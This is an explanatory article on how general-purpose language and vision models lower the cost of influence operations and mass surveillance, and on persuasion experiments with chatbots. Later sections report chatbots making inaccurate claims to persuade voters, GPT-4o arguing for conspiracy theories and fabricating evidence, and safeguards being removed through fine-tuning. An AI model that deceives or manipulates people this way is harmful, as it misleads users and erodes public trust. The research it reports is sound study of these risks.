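# Misinformation and automated surveillance as dual-use harms of general-purpose language and vision models

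## What makes a general-purpose model dual-use?

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can write, summarise, classify and answer questions. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Most well-known LLMs and VLMs are general-purpose, meaning that each can do many tasks and its developers did not build it for any particular one. The same model can draft a letter, translate it, shorten it, or list the people it mentions.

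A model is dual-use when the same capability can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Researchers usually give misleading content and surveillance as examples of the harmful uses of general-purpose models. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent. It becomes disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Automated surveillance is the use of machines to collect or analyse information about people, with little human attention per person. It includes attribute inference, which means working out a personal fact that the person did not state, such as age or home town, and deanonymisation, which means linking a nameless or pseudonymous record to a real person.

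The term "dual use" predates AI and has had several meanings, which Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) try to untangle in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*. Export-control law applies it to goods with both civilian and military applications. Biologists apply it to research that promises a large benefit but carries a large risk, such as the 2005 reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. In its loosest sense it covers anything people could use for good or bad ends, including kitchen knives, whose makers nobody holds responsible for stabbings. Grinbaum and Adomaitis consider a narrower test, a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use, and conclude that research on powerful LLMs belongs with the dual-use research that biologists already treat with special care. Scale matters for both misinformation and surveillance. People wrote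 propaganda and read other people's letters long before computers, but the cost of labour largely limited them, and these models reduce that cost.

### One model, many tasks

Why one model can do so much follows from the way developers train it. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's research group, working on speech recognition, split the problem in two, a history that Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, recount. To find the likeliest sentence *w* for a recorded sound *s*, one can write

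p(w | s) ∝ p(s | w) × p(w)

The first factor concerns sound and is useful only for speech. The second, p(w), is the language model, which gives the probability of a sentence in the language. An engineer can reuse it for any other task that produces sentences.

A present-day LLM takes over the task-specific part as well. The user puts both the instruction and the material into the prompt *x*, and the model produces the answer *y* a word (strictly, a piece of a word) at a time:

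p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Translation, summarization and question answering all have this form and differ only in *x*. The formula has no term for the user's purpose.

GPT-2 was an early demonstration that training a language model on one general task can make it capable of others. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The company collected the pages by following links that Reddit users had rated well. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reported that the model could translate, summarise and answer questions at a rudimentary level without any training on those tasks. On a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it scored 70.7%, compared with a previous record of 63.7% and a human score above 92%. OpenAI's explanation was that sufficiently varied text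 already contains demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a web page that gives a French sentence followed by its English meaning demonstrates translation.

Vision-language models (VLMs) extend language models to images. They cut each image into a grid of patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and process these lists together with the words of the question.

The harmful counterpart of a useful task is often the same operation applied to different material. A model that translates a health ministry's vaccination leaflet into twelve languages can do the same with a propagandist's invented story, and the propagandist doesn't need to employ a speaker of any of them. A model that condenses a thousand pages of contracts for a lawyer can also condense a thousand intercepted messages for a security service, work that was once limited by how many people the service could pay to read.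 A vision model that tells a blind person what is in a tin they have photographed can also check every frame from street cameras for a man in a red coat.

*V-LUMEN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example of how one technical improvement serves both beneficial and harmful uses. The researchers attached an extra memory to Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model (VLM) with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and tested it on sets of questions it had not trained on. Accuracy rose from 2% to about 10% on questions blind people had asked about their own photographs, and from 11% to 37% on questions about text in photographs. These scores are low, the model is very small, and the researchers did not test any surveillance task. But software that reads a shop sign for a blind pedestrian can also use that sign to work out where a stranger was standing,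 and Choi and colleagues warn in their impact statement that making capable VLMs easier to deploy lowers the barrier to surveillance.

Agents and open-weight models also widen the range of uses. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps and can use tools such as web search, so it can gather posts, translate them and sort them by author without a person directing each step. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run or change it outside the developer's control.

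### Three routes to harm

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, requires authors to fill in a checklist on the consequences of their work. *CanViT* (Berreby, Du and colleagues, 2026) reprints a version that distinguishes harm from misuse, harm from intended use when the technology works correctly, and harm from intended use when it gives wrong results.

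The familiar case is deliberate misuse, such as using a model to invent a hundred eyewitness accounts of a riot or to search a former partner's photographs for clues to their new address.

Lawful use that works as intended can also cause harm, though this gets less attention. Suppose an employer, in a country that permits it, has a model summarise all staff messages each evening and report who is unhappy. The summaries are accurate, but staff can no longer complain to one another in private. A comparable case in persuasion is a political party that sends every voter a differently worded, technically true message.

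Describing a system's errors takes several measures, because a single accuracy figure can hide them. Suppose software looks for 100 wanted people among a million passers-by, finds 90 of them, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Its recall, the share of all true cases that a system finds, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of people who should not be flagged but are, is 1%. Since 1% of the other 999,900 people is 9,999, the software raises 10,089 flags in all. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore below 1%, and almost all the people who face the consequences of a flag are innocent.

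Language models can also produce misinformation by mistake, without anyone intending to deceive. Weidinger and colleagues trace this to training, because a statistical method that learns which words tend to follow others is poorly placed to tell correct statements from incorrect ones. Someone who asks for medical advice may receive a fluent but wrong answer and pass it on in good faith.

Harms from a model's errors and harms from its accurate use need different remedies, which sometimes conflict. Better accuracy reduces the harm from errors, but it does not protect an employee whose employer reads their messages correctly, and it makes a stalker's search more likely to succeed.

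### How the concern became standard

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 drew wide attention to the problem. In its February 2019 announcement, the company listed writing assistants, dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition as likely beneficial uses, and misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam as likely misuses. Because of these misuses, it withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters and published a much smaller one of 124 million. It described the decision as an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November, while outside partners studied the risks.

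The findings of OpenAI's partners on GPT-2 were largely inconclusive. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that further training on extremist writing could make the model produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

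OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse over the nine months. This result is weak, partly because the company could not be aware of all threats, as it acknowledged. GPT-2 also often needed several attempts to produce a good passage, which limited its use to propagandists, so its record is a poor guide to how the far stronger models that followed might be misused.

Withholding GPT-2 limited access to its capabilities only temporarily. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, but the model's parameters leaked 12 days later.

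In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, sorted 21 risks of language models into six areas. They classed false output that no user intended as a "misinformation harm" and deliberate deception as a malicious use, alongside fraud, help with cyberattacks, and "illegitimate surveillance and censorship". Inferring private facts about people falls under another area, information hazards, where the concern is that the model infers them *correctly*. A lawful and accurate monitoring programme does not fit easily under either malicious uses or information hazards, since it may be neither malicious nor a leak.

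They left out models that combine language with vision and did not weigh risks against benefits, but their scheme has lasted. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that merges many such lists, used a later version as its starting framework, partly because it was among the most cited. That version lists both the spread of false information and cheaper disinformation as "observed" risks, while other risks are only anticipated.

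Meanwhile, conferences made disinformation and surveillance routine examples of harmful use. NeurIPS required broader impact statements with papers in 2020. When NeurIPS (2021) moved to a checklist, it listed both as examples of malicious or unintended use. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for research on language technology, uses much the same wording. The NeurIPS code of ethics also has a separate entry on surveillance, under which researchers should consult local law before they collect or analyse surveillance data in bulk.

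It is unclear how much impact statements change researchers' work. Berreby and colleagues, who built a general-purpose vision model that examines a scene through a series of glimpses, wrote that derivatives of nearly all such models might end up in surveillance technology, and they invited later researchers to consider the consequences. They also answered the checklist's question about safeguards by saying that none applied, because their work posed no direct risk of that kind. The two answers are consistent under the conference's rules, which call for discussion of a harm only where a direct path leads to it. But a general-purpose model can lead to harm by many indirect paths, and every developer along such a path can give the same answer. Impact statements show that researchers foresee surveillance uses, but not how often those uses occur.

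*Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examines how computer-vision research is used, drawing on more than 19,000 papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition between 1990 and 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), the number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s, with the United States and China far ahead of other countries. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. Kalluri and colleagues also noticed that papers often referred to people as "objects", which can obscure the research's use in surveillance.

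These figures support a close link between the research and surveillance, but they have limits. The conference grew over those decades, so a fivefold rise in the number of papers does not necessarily mean a fivefold rise in their share. With a sample of 100, the percentages could be off by six or seven points either way. A patent's owner may never use the invention, and "data about humans" is a broad category that includes the data a car extracts to brake for a pedestrian. The sample also ends in 2020, before general-purpose VLMs came into wide use, so it covers research that those models draw on but provides little evidence of how people now use them.

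### What the request leaves out

It is difficult to build a model that declines harmful tasks, because the harm often depends on who uses the output and on whom, and the request may state neither. A wedding planner could send the prompt "Summarise these messages and list everyone who plans to come on Saturday", and so could a police officer preparing arrests at a demonstration. In both cases the model receives only the messages and the instruction, without information about how someone obtained the messages, whether the people who wrote them consented, or what will happen to the list. Grinbaum and Adomaitis make the same point about single phrases, since calling someone a dog is an insult in some settings and harmless in others.

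A little arithmetic shows what this costs. Let *q* be the share of people sending a given request who mean harm, *H* the damage from helping one of them, and *B* the benefit from helping anyone else. If the model has only the request to go on, it must treat the whole group alike, and answering does more good than harm when

(1 − q) × B > q × H

If one in 10,000 requests to summarise a bundle of messages comes from someone who stole them, refusing all such requests stops one thief for every 9,999 other people it turns away. For instructions on building a weapon, the harm from a single answer, *H*, may be large enough to justify that. In misinformation and surveillance, a single answer, such as a translated post or a described photograph, usually does little damage, but fifty thousand of them may amount to a campaign or a watch list. A model that handles each request separately cannot detect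 this accumulation.

The wording of some requests suggests harmful intent. A request for 200 fake reviews from 200 invented customers, for example, is hard to interpret as innocent, and a model can refuse it on that basis. But the user can reword the request, split it into innocuous parts, or claim to be a researcher.

Weidinger and colleagues suggest addressing a risk at the point where it originates. That works well when a model leaks private data from its training text, because the developer can remove the data. The ability to translate or summarise has no equivalent point, because removing it for propagandists would remove it for everyone. Much of the information useful for detecting misuse is therefore outside the model. A company that hosts a model can see which accounts send requests, how often, and in what pattern, and can restrict access accordingly. The developer can see none of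 this once someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

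## How much cheaper do models make misleading content and surveillance?

How much money a model saves a propagandist or an eavesdropper depends on how much paid time it replaces. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) is an early attempt to calculate these savings for short social media posts. Its dollar figures are out of date because they are based on the models and prices of mid-2023, but the method still works with newer models and prices.

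### What a post costs

Propagandists don't publish what they pay, so Musser estimated wages and output from press reports on Russian operations, chiefly the Internet Research Agency, a company that paid staff to post from fake accounts. The reports implied pay of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and between 5 and 25 posts an hour. Random draws from these ranges gave an average cost of $0.44 per human-written post. A model-written post that nobody checked cost at most $0.024.

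Musser expected most operations to keep a person in the loop, who would read each draft and approve, lightly edit or reject it. In a simplified notation, a post that a person writes costs

w / h

where *w* is the hourly wage and *h* the number of posts written per hour. A post that a model drafts and a person checks costs

(g + w/r) / p

where *g* is the cost of generating one draft, *r* the number of drafts a person can review per hour, and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. The division by *p* is there because the operator pays for the rejected drafts too. If half are usable, each post takes two drafts on average.

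As a hypothetical example, suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and can either write 10 posts or review 120 machine-written drafts in that time. Each draft costs a tenth of a cent to generate, and half the drafts are usable. A human-written post then costs $2.00, and a usable machine-drafted one costs (0.001 + 20/120) / 0.5, or about $0.34. The model accounts for 0.2 cents of that, and the reviewer's time accounts for the rest.

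The example assumes people review twelve times as fast as they write, which is more favorable to the model than Musser's assumed speed-up of two to ten times. Musser took that range from studies of programmers using code suggestions because nobody had measured the speed-up for propagandists. With a speed-up of six, the cost in the example is about $0.67.

Generating text costs so little that using a model saves money roughly whenever *p*, the share of usable drafts, is greater than *h*/*r*. Musser estimated an average break-even point of 25% usable drafts, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. A model that produced usable drafts three times out of four would cut the cost of writing by about two thirds and save $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, with an interval of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Twitter's published data on accounts it removed between 2018 and 2021 suggest that operations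 tied to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each exceeded ten million posts.

A saving of three million dollars is not much to a government. By one count that Musser cites, states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations in less than two years. The saving matters more to those who could not previously afford a campaign, an effect that the security writer Bruce Schneier stressed in *Political Disinformation and AI* before the 2024 US election. Schneier reported that US cybersecurity officials expected "domestic actors" to join Russia, China and Iran.

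Musser also looked at whether a company that hosts a model could make propaganda expensive again by detecting and banning propagandists. If propagandists had no other model, a 10% chance of detection per output would remove their incentive to use the hosted one. But if an open-weight model performed 90% as well, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-post campaign, because the propagandist would switch models. A state would also gain little by secretly training its own model. Musser assumed that training would cost $4.6 million, so the state would have to produce some 410 million posts before it saved money compared with adapting an open-weight model for $600.

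### Dropping the reviewer

In the invented example, an operator who posts every draft unread pays a tenth of a cent per post, about 1/335 of the price of a reviewed post. But half of the unread posts are unusable by the operator's own standard. For example, they may be off topic, argue for the wrong side, or reveal the operation. In April 2023 a researcher found networks of Twitter accounts posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because nobody had checked the output.

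Whether that matters depends on the campaign. An operator who has spent a year building up an account for a fake local journalist can lose it to one absurd post. The same post would do little harm to an operator who only wants to flood a hashtag with irrelevant content, and Musser thought existing models were already good enough for such campaigns of distraction. An operator could also read one draft in twenty, which would bring the cost to just under one cent per post and still catch a fault that affects every draft.

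Research on legitimate businesses points to the same trade-off. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of LLM use in computer security teams, concludes that accuracy and the cost of correcting errors matter most, ahead of the price of the LLM, and that full automation is often not the cheapest option. But it assumes that the final work must match human quality. Propagandists can accept worse work, as can security services that are willing to accuse the wrong people.

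Better models change this calculation mainly by raising *p*, the usable share. Raising it from 50% to 90% in the example lowers the cost with review from 34 cents to 19 and weakens the case for reviewing at all.

### What reading a message costs

Suppose an organisation wants to read one million messages a day, again with invented figures. A person who reads 200 messages an hour for $20 an hour costs 10 cents a message. Reading them all would take 625 people on eight-hour shifts and cost $100,000 a day. If each message is 300 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), a model would have to process 300 million tokens a day, which would cost $30 at $0.10 per million tokens. If the model flags 1% of the messages for people to check, the checking takes 50 hours and adds $1,000 a day.

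The ten-cent token price is an assumption, but actual prices support much the same conclusion. According to Musser, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-4 in 2023. At that rate, the reading would have cost $18,000 a day, though this is probably too high because companies usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answers multiple-choice questions in PhD-level science for $0.0004 each, with 75% accuracy. Judging whether a message mentions a protest is presumably no harder, so reading a message probably costs no more than that.

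| Who reads the million messages | Reading | Checking the 1% flagged | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $100,000 | none | $100,000 |
| GPT-4 at its 2023 price | $18,000 | $1,000 | $19,000 |
| A model at an assumed $0.10 per million tokens | $30 | $1,000 | $1,030 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.0004 a message | $400 | $1,000 | $1,400 |

In the last two rows, people again cost more than the model. This may have been true as early as 2023, because GPT-3.5, a weaker model, cost a thirtieth as much as GPT-4, and using it to process the messages would have cost about $600.

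The saving grows when someone asks a second question of the same messages. An organisation that wanted to search a year of stored messages again, this time for people who discussed a particular strike, would have to pay human readers another $36.5 million. A model could reread the archive for about $11,000 at the assumed token price. More complex tasks cost more. An agent's attempt to identify the person behind a pseudonymous account costs between $1 and $4, which is trivial for one target but adds up to between $1 million and $4 million for a million targets.

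### How fast prices are falling

Roodman and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on a standard test (a benchmark) fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Reaching 75% on the science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, four hundredths of a cent with GPT-5.6 Luna. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. None of them tests whether a model can write a convincing comment in Serbian or read slang.

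Other estimates of how fast prices are falling differ, some widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year, on one set of competition mathematics problems, to a thousandfold. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted index from more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length before they answer use more tokens, and token use grew faster than token prices fell. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data moved Zhu's index by 0.49 log points a year, so the 0.73 figure depends heavily on which benchmarks are used.

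Zhu's index covers the range of models on sale, whereas Roodman and Bye look only for the cheapest one that reaches a fixed score. Roodman and Bye's measure better fits someone who needs passable comments or a rough sorting of messages, since they can buy the cheapest model that will do. Even so, the 13-fold figure probably overstates how fast prices fall for these tasks. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when the level is new but only 4.7-fold two years later, and models have been able to summarise text and write short posts for years. Zhu's per-task result is more relevant to agents that work through many steps.

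Even a 13-fold fall in model prices hardly matters to operators who keep human reviewers. In the example of the 34-cent post, it would save less than a fifth of a cent. Falling prices matter mostly to operators who have already decided not to use human reviewers.

### Audiences and credible accounts

In March 2023, after someone leaked Meta's language model LLaMA, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that the cost of producing lies was not what held influence operations back. Slightly weaker models had been freely available for years, yet Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented malicious use outside a research study. Plenty of careless or lazy use had come to light over the same period, such as bot-written stories that swamped a science fiction magazine, so it seemed unlikely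 that malicious use was common but unnoticed. They compared disinformation to spam, where the hard part is finding the few people who will fall for it. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* they went further, writing that the bottleneck "has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it".

Musser's paper is consistent with this. It covers only the cost of writing, and it notes that maintaining a large stock of fake accounts often costs more. Schneier also called distribution the hard part, because a propagandist needs accounts to post from and other accounts to boost the posts, and companies such as Meta have become better at finding them.

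In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to discuss politics with a chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost about $3.63 in advertising and 5 cents in computing, so a free model would have reduced the total by little more than 1%. The total fell to $2.64 per conversation when they offered people a dollar to take part, and to $2.39 when they recruited through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants.

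From these figures and the opinion changes they measured in surveys, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in their survey but that the advertisements would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they asked. At the median guess of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The chatbot was also hard to scale up. They estimated that if 130 million Americans had seen the Meta advertisement that offered a dollar, 1.1 million would have had conversations in which they wrote at least two messages, and those conversations would have produced 57,000 votes.

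One reply to the distribution argument is that writing affects distribution. Musser notes that platforms often detect a network because its accounts paste the same text or make the same non-native language mistakes. A model can give each account its own fluent wording, which makes credible accounts cheaper to create, though it doesn't remove other clues, such as shared internet addresses or accounts opened in the same week. Interconnects' *Disinformation with LLMs* likewise argues that AI could change how malicious content spreads as well as how people make it.

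Chatbots may also become a way to distribute misleading content. An article in Lawfare acknowledges that fears of a wave of AI-made falsehoods in the 2024 elections were largely overblown, even though US intelligence agencies had documented many foreign uses of generative AI. It argues that the greater danger is what chatbots absorb and repeat as they replace search engines. A propagandist whose claims end up in a chatbot's answers doesn't need to buy an advertisement or build up an account to reach the people already using it. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025, and the number has grown a great deal since.

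Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for personalised conversation, which can persuade people better than a message sent to everyone. They thought this, rather than cheaper messages, was probably the biggest threat from LLMs, and said they would defer to the evidence as it came in. In 2023 they relied on a lack of documented misuse. Misuse has since been documented, but this doesn't affect their argument about distribution, because a campaign can use a model for every post and still reach nobody.

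### Access to data, and people to act

Unlike misleading content, surveillance doesn't need its targets to click on anything or believe anything. It used to be limited by the labour of understanding what it collected. Schneier on Security's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) makes this argument by distinguishing surveillance from spying. A detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where they went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while a detective who spies on them reports what they said. (Automated surveillance, as defined earlier, includes both.) Phones, payment cards and apps made surveillance in the narrower sense cheap for whole populations, but spying stayed expensive because somebody had to listen to the recordings. Software could search for keywords, but this was crude and easy to evade.

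Schneier expected summarisation to remove that limit. A model can sort millions of conversations by topic, trace how a rumour spread, or identify a group's leader by finding someone whose instructions others pass on. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, made a similar claim about profiling in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). He said that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points was once impractical and is now trivial. Neither offers measurements of how well the models do these tasks, and Schneier concedes that the tools miss important things and make mistakes, though he adds that people do too.

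One objection is that surveillance also requires obtaining the messages, and the $30 in the example covers only processing them. A government that wants private messages has to intercept them, compel a company to hand them over, buy them or break into phones. End-to-end encryption makes most of this harder because even the company that carries a message can't read it. A model's ability to summarise doesn't make any of these methods much cheaper. The saving goes mainly to those who already hold the data, such as an employer with its staff's messages, a platform with its users' posts, or a state that has been recording calls for years without enough people to listen to them.

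Someone also has to act on the results. Many of the 10,000 flagged messages will come from innocent people. Suppose the reviewers in the example dismiss 95% of the messages, leaving 500 cases a day. If each case takes an investigator one eight-hour day at the same $20 an hour, the follow-up costs $80,000 a day, nearly as much as paying people to read everything would have cost. A service with 50 investigators could look into a tenth of the cases.

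A shortage of human investigators may protect people from automated surveillance, but how much is uncertain. Schneier points out that people who know they are constantly watched conform and censor themselves, even if most of them are never investigated. Some penalties don't require an officer either, since a platform can suspend an account automatically and an employer can drop a name from a promotion list. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts that within 20 years AI will make up 99% of the workforce in government, the armed forces and private companies, including the police. If that happened, surveillance would no longer be limited by a shortage of people to read the collected material or investigate what it shows.

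## Does AI-made text or imagery change what people believe?

Propagandists have to persuade people as well as reach them. To test whether AI-made material can change minds, researchers randomly assign people to see it or not, ask everyone the same question afterwards, and compare the average answers. Because the assignment is random, other differences between the groups should roughly cancel out.

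The reported size of an effect depends on how researchers measure it. If someone's support for a policy moves from 45 to 55 on a scale of 0 to 100, that is a ten-point change, but a survey that counts only supporters and opponents records a switch from one side to the other. Many small moves near the midpoint can therefore look like a large change in the share who agree. Some researchers instead report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

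### Reading an article

An early test used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian, and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic. They gave the model a sentence or two stating the original's main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles to imitate. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 US adults. As a control, each person rated the main claims of four of the original articles without reading anything. They then rated the main claims of the other two after reading an article on each.

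Without an article, 24.4% of people agreed with the claims. After reading GPT-3's version, 43.5% did, and after reading the real propaganda, 47.4% did. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles never made the intended claim, and leaving them out raised its figure to 45.6%, which was not significantly different from the figure for the real propaganda. With better-written prompts and only the best of three articles on each topic, the figure was 52.7%. This last figure overstates how persuasive the model's articles were, because Goldstein and colleagues picked the best articles using the survey's own results, and some of those articles probably did well by luck.

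The 19-point rise over the control figure is hard to interpret. One of the claims was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall with Mexico. Someone who has never heard this before, and has just read that it is true, has little reason to disagree a minute later. The comparison with real propaganda is more informative because people read both kinds of article under the same conditions. It suggests that a 2020 model could already do most of the propagandists' writing, but not that their articles had much influence on the public.

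### Conversations

A chatbot can answer a reader's objections, which an article can't. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents personal information about the person they were debating. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds of people moving towards their opponent's view were 81.7% higher than in a debate between two people. If half of the participants would have moved towards a human opponent, about 65% would have moved towards GPT-4, with a margin of error from 56% to 72%. Without the information, the odds were 21.3% higher with GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance.

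That result supported the common fear that AI models will persuade people by tailoring arguments to each person's weak points, but later experiments give this fear less support. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested three ways of personalising a chatbot's arguments and found an average gain of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale.

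Hackenburg and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Unlike Argyle and colleagues, they found that talking with a model was much more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month after talking with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained.

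Making a model bigger increased its effect on people's beliefs less than changing how developers trained and instructed it. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

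Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to pick from at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as one version of GPT-4o. The second model was trained on 56,283 conversations with people who reported their opinions. A propagandist with a modest budget could use the same method, but would need a similar collection of conversations.

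The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. Automated fact-checking, which the researchers compared with the work of professionals, rated 81% of claims across all the conversations as accurate. But when the researchers told the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining every effective technique would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be false, while the average chatbot made fewer than one false claim.

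False claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly rather than the reason the chatbots persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps.

The advantage of fact-heavy arguments also varies between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants and seven newer models. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but roughly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 20 percentage points to 11. Conversations in which a chatbot urged people to do something, such as sign a petition,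 were associated with larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so a chatbot may have urged action more often when someone already seemed receptive.

They also compared chatbots with a real campaign advertisement about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. The ad, a video of 30 to 60 seconds, raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, using an older model, found no significant difference between the two. The newer chatbots seem to be more persuasive, but they also had more time than the ad. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote over 600 words, several times as many as a speaker can fit into a minute.

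### Elections

Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change than opinions about tuition rules. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who initially opposed the candidate. According to Brewminate, Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved more than two towards Trump.

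Effects were larger outside the US presidential race. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland before the 2025 national elections there, according to Scientific American. Brewminate reports an average shift of ten points in those countries. Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and opinions moved by more than ten points. One plausible explanation is that most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Harris, while few had thought much about psychedelics.

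The researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But across countries and models, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. A campaign could therefore spread misinformation even through a chatbot it had told to be truthful.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

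Most positions on ordinary political issues are neither true nor false, so experiments on them reveal little about whether a model persuades people of falsehoods as easily as truths. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The 3,996 participants, all US adults, each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 took part, so that a chatbot had room to move them in either direction. The chatbot then argued either that the theory was true or that it was false. Participants typically wrote four or five messages. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false and only 2% as true.

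For the first experiment, the researchers removed the safeguards from a version of GPT-4o through further training and allowed it to invent evidence. On average, the model raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance.

The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. When the chatbot argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. It persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, but persuaded fewer to abandon one almost entirely.

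OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made little difference. The standard GPT-4o argued for the theories in 97% of conversations, as often as the altered version, and raised belief by 11.9 points. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

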